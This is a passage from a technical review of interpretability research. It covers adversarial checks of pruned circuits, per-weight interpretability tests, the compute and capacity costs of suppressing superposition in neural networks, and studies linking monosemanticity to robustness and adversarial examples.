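Another commenter, who works on dividing models' weights into parts, explained how removing many nodes at once can mislead. Suppose node A adds 3 to an output and node B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, but removing either one alone changes the output by 3. A pruning method can therefore select a set of nodes to remove whose effects cancel in whatever way gives the right answer.

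The commenter suggests removing different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of always removing all of them. The subsets can be chosen at random or by an adversary that tries to maximize the loss. If a circuit leaves out both nodes A and B, the adversary can expose the error by removing only one. The method also removes the need to freeze LayerNorm. But an adversary that can choose a new subset for every input might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so the commenter's team makes the adversary use the same subset for a whole batch.

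Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried this on an ordinary language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weight matrices into simple parts and looked for the parts that predict "her" after "The princess lost". They compared a circuit found by ordinary pruning with one found by pruning against an adversary. The table shows the probability each circuit gave to "her", which the full model gave a probability of 0.586.

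| Parts outside the circuit | Ordinary circuit, 6 parts | Adversarial circuit, 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Reduced by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Reduced by an adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit left out the parts that stop the model from predicting other words, so an adversary could easily make it fail. It had looked convincing because it seemed to carry the information that a princess is female to the next word and to recognize that "lost" often comes before a pronoun. It also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". Random removal did not reveal the flaw, which suggests that the weaker version of the commenter's proposal may not be enough. One warning sign was that the circuit gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did.

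A second example shows how ordinary pruning can hide a whole step. The full model gave a probability of 0.547 to closing an angle bracket. When Braun and colleagues removed the relevant parts of one attention layer's output, this fell to 0.015. Removing the same parts from a circuit of 158 parts, along with everything outside the circuit, left the probability close to 1. When an adversary chose what to remove outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021, much closer to the full model's result.

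Braun and colleagues expect the same problem in most methods that find circuits by removing everything else. Their model was dense and their units were parts of weight matrices, so the increase from 6 parts to 150 does not indicate how much the circuits in weight-sparse models would grow. An adversarial test of sparse and dense models at the same loss would show whether the sparse models still have an advantage.

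### Testing one weight at a time

The study of individual weights by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoids some of these problems. It doesn't require choosing a task, and it removes only one weight at a time, so the rest of the model stays close to its normal state. Removing one weight from the Python model raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only on the words "import" and "from" undid all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid none. A program that applied to a random half of the tokens would undo only about half the damage, short of the 75% needed to pass.

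The advantage of sparse models depends on how strict the test is. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), an earlier version of the study, reports that 17% to 35% of nonzero weights passed in sparse models and 5% to 9% in dense ones. These figures come from a single sample of new text. On that test, weights in the sparse story model were only about twice as likely to pass as weights in the dense one, compared with six times on the stricter test over ten samples. (The final paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither set of results.)

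The stricter test lowered pass rates more for the dense models because their scores were less stable. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, where about half the variation came from the choice of text.

The comparison also depends on how many nonzero weights each model has. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the two story models as having the same architecture, which would give the dense one about 50 times as many as the sparse one. But the only dense model Drori lists is much narrower than the sparse ones and has 1.4 million weights, while the sparse model with about 2% of its weights nonzero has 0.5 million nonzero weights. If they compared these models, the dense one has only about three times as many. Applying the strict pass rates to all nonzero weights would then give about 48,000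 interpretable weights in the sparse model and 21,000 in the dense one.

Weights with a larger effect on the loss were easier to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal raised the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strict test. The dense models had very few weights with such a large effect. Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, but were always higher for the sparse models. The rates therefore reflect the program writer's skill as well as how easy the weights are to describe.

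A weight can pass the test without being monosemantic. Many of the programs only check whether the current token is on a list, so a weight that matters for several unrelated tokens can pass if a short list covers them. One such list contained "th", "ode" and "b".

Conversely, a weight can seem to give a neuron a second meaning when it does not. In the sparse story model, the neuron for verbs such as "said" receives strongly negative inputs on "is" and "are". Its activation function, GELU, maps large negative inputs to almost exactly zero and the neuron's average input of −2 to about −0.05. The neuron's output is therefore near zero on "is" and "are", as it is on most other words, so the rest of the network receives almost no separate signal for them.

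Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their programs describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They tested the programs on new samples of the same kind of text, so the descriptions may fail on other kinds. Removing weights one at a time can also miss functions that several weights share. If two weights can perform the same function, removing either one has little effect, so both seem unimportant.

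## What suppressing superposition costs

Training a network for monosemantic neurons can make it less capable or increase the compute it needs. A layer of a given width holds fewer features if they can't overlap. A wider network might make up for this lost capacity, but faster hardware can't. Some methods also leave most of the network idle or set to zero, and current chips gain little from this. Better software could reduce that inefficiency.

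### How loss falls with width

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, a pattern called a neural scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition is one cause. They trained a variant of Elhage and colleagues' copying network, with n features and m dimensions. Some features appear more often than others, and each takes a random value between 0 and 2 when present.

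The researchers used weight decay to control superposition without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay shrinks feature vectors until those for rare features disappear. They could also reverse it, so that it pulled every vector towards a length of 1. Every feature then kept a vector, and the vectors had to overlap.

With weak superposition, the network stores roughly the m most frequent features and outputs zero for the rest. Each time a dropped feature occurs, it adds its squared value to the loss, which is 4/3 on average:

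loss ≈ (4/3) × (total frequency of the dropped features)

The loss therefore depends on how common the dropped features are. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. If there are far more features than dimensions, the loss falls with the width m as 1/m^(α−1). When α is 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the network drops no features, and the loss comes from interference. When many more than m vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least about 1/√m. Interference adds the square of the overlap to the loss, so the loss falls roughly as 1/m. This scaling held for very different distributions of feature frequency. In networks with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law and linearly,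 respectively. But when frequencies follow a steep power law, with an exponent α above about 1.5, the loss exponent rises to roughly 2(α − 1), a rule that Liu and colleagues observed but did not derive.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 10,240 features with α = 1.2, and exactly one is present at a time. The 200 most common features account for about 80% of all occurrences. A network that stores only those 200 drops the other 10,040 and has a loss of (4/3) × 0.196, or about 0.26.

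Suppose that all 10,240 features have vectors of length 1 in the same 200 dimensions, and that no two overlap by more than 1/√200. A feature with a value of 2 then adds at most 2/√200 to any other output. A bias of −2/√200 on every output brings this interference to zero or below, and the ReLU sets any negative values to zero. The bias also lowers the correct output by up to 2/√200, so the loss is at most (2/√200)², or 0.02.

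| Dimensions | Occurrences dropped without sharing | Loss without sharing | Loss with sharing, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 0.26 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 15% | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 800 | 11% | 0.15 | 0.005 |

Without sharing, the network would need about 6,600 dimensions to reach a loss of 0.02, or 33 times as many.

The example overstates the benefit of sharing dimensions, because trained networks only approximate such even overlaps and several features often occur together. The result also depends on the feature frequencies. If α is 2, the 200 most common features account for 99.7% of occurrences, and dedicated dimensions give a loss of only 0.004, which is lower than the loss from this shared arrangement. How much suppressing superposition harms a language model therefore depends on how common its less frequent features are, which nobody has measured.

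### What the fit to language models leaves open

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the output matrix, which holds one vector per token. No token's vector had shrunk to zero, although there were far more tokens than dimensions, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses on four collections of text to

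L = C/mᵃ + L₀

where C and a are the same for every model, and L₀ is different for each combination of model family and text. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. An earlier scaling law, fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, implies 0.88 ± 0.06.

Token frequencies follow a power law with α near 1. If the models dropped rare tokens, their loss should fall much more slowly than it does, so the fit is evidence against that explanation. But it doesn't prove that superposition causes the scaling law. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats tokens as features and measures only the output matrix, not the layers in between. It therefore provides no direct evidence about MLP neurons, which most of the methods for reducing polysemanticity try to change.

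The wider models were also deeper, so the fit can't separate the two effects. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to do so with the formula

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ measures training time and ℓ is the number of layers. It fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well, but they fixed the exponents in advance and had only six Pythia models for estimating the effects of width and depth. If the formula is right and developers divide their compute optimally, width accounts for a third of the loss that further scaling could remove. Liu and Gore call this a hypothesis. The more common view is that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the data, with models learning frequent skills first.

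The fit also includes no language models trained without superposition. All of its models represent more tokens than they have dimensions, so it describes how loss falls when features overlap and can't be used to estimate how much loss would rise if overlap were prevented.

Unlike researchers who want monosemantic neurons, Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the theory to training time and finds that the speed of learning in a toy model without superposition depends on the statistics of the data.

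### When extra neurons are cheap

A wider network can make up for lost capacity, and the extra neurons need not take more computation if most of them stay idle. *Sparse Transformer* comes close to this but doesn't achieve it. Each layer has to compute the inputs to all its neurons before it can choose the eight largest, so only the second half of its work can become cheaper. Across the 35 models in the study, the loss roughly follows

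L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per dimension of the residual stream and K is the number active. By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and widening the layer from 4 neurons per dimension to 32 lowers it by about 8%. The cost of sparse activity is therefore small if extra width is cheap, at least on children's stories.

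### Why scattered zeros waste a GPU

Weight sparsity increases compute much more. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* estimates that its models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

Part of the reason is the design of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks. Most of their speed comes from Tensor Cores, which multiply blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, they can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The GPU copies a block from its main memory into a small, fast memory, multiplies it and writes back the result. This is efficient only if most of the numbers in the block are useful.

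Gao and colleagues' method keeps the largest weights regardless of their position, so the zeros follow no regular pattern. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights (32,768 in total) contains about 33 nonzero weights. Nearly every block contains a nonzero weight, so the GPU can skip almost none of them and does about 1,000 multiplications for each useful one.

The GPU could instead fetch the nonzero weights one by one, but this requires its slower general-purpose cores. Gao and colleagues found this faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Tensor Cores can also exploit a pattern of at least two zeros in every group of four weights. In theory this doubles their speed, but the researchers usually gained less.

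### What better software could recover

Gao and colleagues don't say how much of the penalty comes from hardware and how much from lost capacity, but their description of the hardware allows a rough estimate for running a finished model. The general-purpose cores overtake the Tensor Cores at about 1% nonzero weights. If the general-purpose cores' running time is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, they should be about ten times faster than the Tensor Cores at 0.1%. The upper limit is about 60 times, because they would process a thousandth of the weights at about one-sixteenth of the speed (60 versus 989). Neither speedup would close a gap of 100 times or more.

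Training is harder to speed up. For each weight matrix, a training step involves three large multiplications: one computes the layer's output, one passes gradients back to earlier layers, and one computes the gradient of the weights. The first two use the sparse matrix, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. The method needs the full result of the third because a weight that is now zero may have to become nonzero again. If the three take equal time in a dense model, training would be at most three times as fast even if the first two took no time.

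Adam also stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. In early experiments, keeping only the most important averages made training noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues think these problems can be solved, for example by approximating the choice of nonzero weights or spreading it over many steps. They kept the dense calculations because rewriting their code would have slowed their research.

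They don't expect even purpose-built chips to make weight-sparse models fully as hardware-efficient as dense ones. A chip that can connect any input to any output needs space for the wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic.

Faster code doesn't restore lost capacity. To measure how much capacity is lost, researchers could compare sparse and dense models that have the same loss, counting only their nonzero weights. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) develops the kind of formulas this would require, relating sparsity, effective size and the amount of training data in vision and language transformers. Gao and colleagues' results don't show how many dense weights each remaining weight is equivalent to.

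Some of the higher loss may come from imperfect training rather than from suppressing superposition. Gao and colleagues report that many neurons become useless during training, and they doubt that their method searches efficiently for the best connections to keep. Performance also depends on which parts of the model are sparse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that Drori's sparse models recover more performance than fully sparse ones by keeping a dense output layer. Liu and colleagues found overlapping token vectors in the output layer of ordinary models, so making that layer sparse may hurt performance especially.

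### Reported penalties

The table lists the penalties for the main methods. Unless it says otherwise, the comparison is with an ordinary dense model.

| Method | What it constrains | Penalty | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative starting biases | Biases at the start of training | None if there are more neurons than features | Toy networks with 512 features |
| SoLU | Weak activations | Like a model 30% to 50% smaller; at most about 5% smaller with an extra LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters, with the LayerNorm |
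| *Sparse Transformer* | Active neurons in each MLP layer | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss | Five layers, trained on children's stories |
| *TopK Language Models* | Active entries in layer outputs | Perplexity of 11.63 instead of 9.33 | 24 layers |
| Topographic training | Differences between neighboring units' weights | Accuracy of 59.6% instead of 61.2% at the strongest setting | Vision transformers, 100 image classes |
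| Legible transformers | Operations each unit can perform | 23.2% instead of 25.4% on LAMBADA | 125 million parameters |
| *Monet* | Experts used on each token | Benchmark average of 0.511 instead of 0.520 | 262,144 experts per layer |
| MoE-X | Experts used and active neurons within them | Perplexity of 19.4 instead of 18.4 for an ordinary mixture | 180 million active parameters in this comparison |
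| Weight-sparse transformers | Nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

These penalties can't be ranked directly because some are measured in accuracy and others in perplexity, model size or compute. The two perplexity results also come from different texts and baselines. They correspond to increases in loss of about 0.22 and 0.05, but the compute needed to undo an increase depends on how much the loss could still fall. In Liu and Gore's formula, the reducible part of the loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute when developers allocate the compute optimally. A model whose reducible loss is 10% higher would need about 1.8 times the compute to catch up, and one whose reducible loss is 50% higher would need about 11 times. A fair ranking would require training all the methods on the same text and comparing the compute each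 needs to reach the same loss.

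## Whether one-feature units make models more robust

Most researchers assume that making neurons interpretable lowers a model's performance, but some have argued that monosemanticity affects performance in other ways. One study from 2024 reported that suppressing monosemantic neurons improved models, while two others reported improvements from encouraging monosemanticity. Some also theorize that superposition helps attackers, because a network whose features overlap may be easier to fool with small changes to its input. All these claims are hard to establish because the methods that change monosemanticity also change other things.

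### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Their main evidence is that ablating a neuron for French text harms a small model much more than a large one. But even in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the loss rose mainly on French text, so the neuron was still specific to French. The large model depended on it less, perhaps because other neurons also detect French.

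To find monosemantic neurons during training, without a list of features, they score each activation z by

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of the neuron's earlier activations. This measures how unusual the activation is, not how many features can cause it. If a neuron outputs 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, φ is (1 − p)/p whenever it is active. A neuron that is active on 1% of inputs scores 99, whether those inputs are all French or come from ten unrelated categories. A neuron that perfectly detects a feature present in half of all inputs scores only 1.

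During training, Wang and colleagues replace the highest-scoring activation with the neuron's average, so later layers don't receive the original value. The effect on earlier layers depends on how the replacement passes gradients back. Suppose the activation is 7, the average is 1, and a higher replacement value would reduce the loss. If the code computes the replacement as 7 − 6 and treats the 6 as a constant, training increases the 7, which strengthens the neuron's response. Wang and colleagues compute it as −7 + 8, with the 8 constant, so training reduces the 7 and weakens the response. They call this method reversed deactivation and remove it after training.

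They tested it on BERT, using the GLUE collection of language tasks, and on an image transformer called Swin, using ImageNet.

| Method | BERT, GLUE average | Smallest Swin, accuracy | Largest Swin, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 79.6 | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Simple replacement (7 − 6) | 79.8 | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| Reversed deactivation | 80.2 | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Reversed deactivation, tuned | 80.5 | 81.1% | 85.2% |

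In a third test, on rain forecasting, the tuned version reduced the squared error by 3.8%, but the untuned version hardly changed it.

These gains are small. The tuned version was selected from 25 combinations of settings, while the BERT baseline came from the original BERT paper instead of a new training run. Two of the nine GLUE scores account for almost two-thirds of the tuned improvement. The significance test for ImageNet treats three model sizes as three repetitions, so it doesn't measure how much a model's accuracy varies between training runs.

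The simple replacement is a bigger problem for the theory. In the largest Swin model, a single training update with reversed deactivation lowered φ by 0.013%, while an update with the simple replacement raised it by 0.044%. If monosemanticity were harmful, the simple replacement should have hurt performance, but it matched or slightly beat the baseline in all three columns of the table. Both methods stop the network from relying on one strong activation, much as dropout does by switching off random units during training. Replacing randomly chosen activations as a comparison would help show whether it matters that the activations are unusual. In BERT and Swin, the method also acted on the outputs of attention layers, which are not neurons in the strict sense.

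### Encouraging decorrelated activations

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the link between monosemanticity and model size. They estimated monosemanticity from the sizes of neurons' incoming weights and biases, using a formula from Gurnee and colleagues. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. Monosemanticity showed no steady trend with size in the GPT-2 family either.

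The formula assumes that neurons with more negative biases represent more features. But in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, the neurons with negative biases were the monosemantic ones, so the measure is too unreliable to establish a trend in either direction.

Yan and colleagues then studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the one people preferred. After DPO, their measure rose in the early layers of GPT-2 models and fell in the later ones. Llama models have no bias terms, so there they measured decorrelation instead, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. DPO also increased decorrelation. They therefore added a penalty on correlated activations to DPO, applied to one layer at a time, and called the result DecPO.

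They tested three models on avoiding toxic text, reframing negative thoughts and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each answer was acceptable. The table gives the average percentage of acceptable answers over the three tasks and includes an L1 penalty on the activations for comparison.

| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
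| Llama-2-7B | 33.6 | 37.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 55.8 | 52.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 49.2 | 50.9 | 53.0 |

DecPO beat ordinary DPO in all nine combinations of model and task, which is better evidence of a benefit than the small changes in BERT and Swin. But DecPO decorrelates activations, and a model could have perfectly decorrelated activations without having any monosemantic neurons. In the earlier example of features A and B in a plane, the cosine similarity between an input with only A and one with only B is zero both before and after the rotation that makes the neurons polysemantic.

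An L1 penalty, unlike decorrelation, favors features that lie along single neurons, yet it improved the overall average by less than one point, compared with more than seven for DecPO. A different penalty strength might have worked better, but these results also give no reason to credit monosemantic neurons with DecPO's gain.

Yan and colleagues suggest that decorrelation prevents overfitting. They argue that, with little data, DPO can keep widening the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers by exploiting superficial cues. However, adding the decorrelation penalty (DecPO) produced wider gaps than DPO alone on both the training and evaluation data. The wider gaps in training don't suggest that the penalty restrained DPO, although those on the evaluation data are consistent with the model having learned more useful features.

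Some details of the tests also make the size of the benefit uncertain. The judge counted excessive hedging as a failure, so a chat model that refused to continue a toxic passage could score badly. The results depended heavily on which layer had the penalty, and the best layer differed between tasks. The sycophancy scores for Llama-3 are all consistent with a test of only 45 examples. If the test was that small, DecPO's improvement from 13.3% to 17.8% would be two more acceptable answers. Llama-3, the newest model, gained the least, so the benefit may not extend to current models.

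### Noisy labels and small datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, argue that monosemantic features make models more robust to errors in their training data. They trained an image network, ResNet-18, without labels, using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. They compared three sets of features from this training:

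- the ordinary network's outputs
- the outputs of a network trained with a ReLU on them, a method called non-negative contrastive learning (NCL)
- the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary network's outputs, with 256 of its 2,048 units active at a time

They then froze the features, gave some of the training images random wrong labels, and trained a linear classifier on each set of features. The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test images from 100 ImageNet classes.

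| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary | Sparse autoencoder | NCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A model can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong because the errors are spread over 99 classes. The correct label appears on 10% of a class's images, and each wrong label on only about 0.9%. NCL gained 13.7 points in this case and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, another image dataset. NCL also held up better when the researchers added noise to the test images or replaced them with sketches and stylized pictures. Its advantage grew as they added more noise.

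A similar change helped when the whole network was trained further on labeled images. Putting a ReLU before the classifier raised accuracy by 3.9 points when only 10% of the training images were available, and by up to 11.9 points when the training data contained wrong labels. With small training sets, the networks with the ReLU did worse on the training images but better on new ones, as one would expect from any effective method for reducing overfitting.

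The linear classifier makes it possible to isolate the effect of monosemanticity. It only computes weighted sums, so rotating its inputs and weights together leaves its predictions unchanged. Rotating the NCL features could make every unit polysemantic, and a classifier trained on the rotated features with plain gradient descent should do about equally well. The advantage must then come from how the features are arranged relative to one another, not from their alignment with single units. For example, sparse features may help because a mislabeled image affects fewer of the classifier's weights. The experiment compares three sets of features but doesn't test a rotated version of any of them.

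The sparse autoencoder result also concerns features extracted after training, so the network itself still has the same polysemantic neurons. The gain shows that a classifier can benefit from a different representation of a network's outputs. Only the experiments that trained networks with a ReLU tested whether a model's own units affect its robustness.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation in which a model must determine which of two features, x₁ and x₂, is larger, using only one dimension. The monosemantic version stores x₁ and the polysemantic version stores x₁ − x₂. Zhang and colleagues score each version by dividing the distance between the averages of the two classes by the product of the standard deviations within the classes. Without noise, the polysemantic version scores 10.2 and the monosemantic version scores 6.2. When at least a quarter of the labels are wrong,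 the monosemantic version scores higher.

But this score depends on the units of measurement. Halving every value of x₁ − x₂ would double its score and put it ahead again, without changing what a classifier could learn from it. The polysemantic version is also ideal for this task, because x₁ is larger than x₂ exactly when x₁ − x₂ is positive. With enough data, a classifier could learn this rule at any noise level below 50%, whereas the best threshold on x₁ alone would be right only about 77% of the time in the paper's example. The paper's trained toy networks, with 40 features in 20 dimensions, are better evidence. Their monosemantic version did worse with clean data and better with noise, but it represented only half the features. Its advantage may come from having fewer features to fit to the noise.

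Zhang and colleagues also tried the idea on a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, using LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Their variant, MonoLoRA, inserts ReLUs into this addition. On one safety classifier, the original model's answers had an average harmfulness score of 4.83. After training on a sentiment task, the score was 7.90 with LoRA and 3.53 with MonoLoRA. After training to follow general instructions, it was 6.12 with LoRA and 6.04 with MonoLoRA. They measured how many of MonoLoRA's activations were zero, but not whether any were monosemantic. The last ReLU also prevents the addition from lowering any output of the layer it modifies, which could limit how much training changes the model.

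Kong and colleagues' work on splitting neurons shows why such controls matter. Shi and colleagues report that the method also improved image classifiers. Kong and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced polysemanticity, but splitting the neurons at random helped nearly as much.

### How interference could help an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. Superposition could make such examples easier to create. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are present at once, but an attacker can change many features together so that their interference adds up.

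Suppose a target feature's direction overlaps with those of 100 other features by 0.1 each, and an attacker can change every feature's value by at most 0.1. Without the overlap, the attacker could raise the reading for the target by only 0.1. With it, the reading can rise by

0.1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.1

which makes an absent feature look fully present. If the attacker's limit is on the total length of the change instead, the effect depends on Scherlis and colleagues' measure of capacity. For a feature whose vector has length 1 and whose capacity is C, the reading can rise 1/√C times as far as it could without overlap. This is 1.4 times for a feature in an opposite pair and 3.2 times for one with a tenth of a dimension.

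Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in their toy models. They hesitated to extend the result to real networks because other theories also explain adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition might be the main cause. They trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often the features were present. The number of features per dimension correlated almost perfectly with vulnerability (r ≈ 0.99).

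Changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs, so Gorton and Lewis tried the reverse experiment. They trained new networks adversarially, on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same feature frequency, these networks had fewer features per dimension, and in the one pair compared in detail, the robust network had about half as much interference. But superposition did not fully determine robustness. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

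Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack is best against a simple classifier. The network compresses its input x to h = Wx and gives each class a the score wₐ·h. To change the prediction from class a to class b with the smallest total change, an attacker should alter the input in proportion to

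Wᵀ(w_b − wₐ)

In trained networks, attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. This is weak evidence about superposition, because in a linear network the search follows the gradient, and the gradient points in the same direction whether or not features overlap.

Their other experiments tested the role of overlap more directly. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. An attack counted as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same, which the researchers could check because they had defined the task. When they forced one class's direction to be at right angles to the rest, attacks on the other classes did not change that class's inputs. Networks trained on correlated inputs tended to arrange their features alike, which also explained why an attack on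 one network can fool another. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks when inputs were uncorrelated, compared with 98% when inputs were correlated across all the classes.

Stevinson and colleagues also proved that rotating the compressed representation does not change the best attack. So if superposition causes vulnerability, aligning features with neurons is not enough to make a network robust. Training would have to reduce the overlap between features, and moving that overlap to another layer could leave the network just as vulnerable. Models with interpretable units can also have other weaknesses. For example, Gao and colleagues fooled their weight-sparse model with a code comment.

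### Attacks on trained image classifiers

The evidence is weaker in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output and measured how much each attack affected classes other than the original and the target. They then correlated these effects with the overlaps between the classes' output directions. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

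These correlations describe the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. Shi and colleagues point out that the classifiers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the narrow layer's width changed. Reducing the overlap between output directions therefore did little to protect the classifiers, perhaps because attackers could exploit earlier layers or weaknesses unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

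Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained to different strengths. They had no way to change superposition in these networks, so they could test only whether robustness affected superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately with the same number of active units. They interpreted this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes activations vary along fewer dimensions, which could make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlap as much as before.

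They also counted the autoencoder features that were active on attacked images. In the last group of layers, a strong attack that takes many small steps raised the average count from 126 to 351. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks activate many interfering features, but an autoencoder trained on normal images might also need more features to describe any unusual activation.

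According to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues (2025) got a different result with another measure. They estimated the number of features in a network from how evenly its activity was spread over an autoencoder's units. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was complex or the network was small, but increased it when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity.
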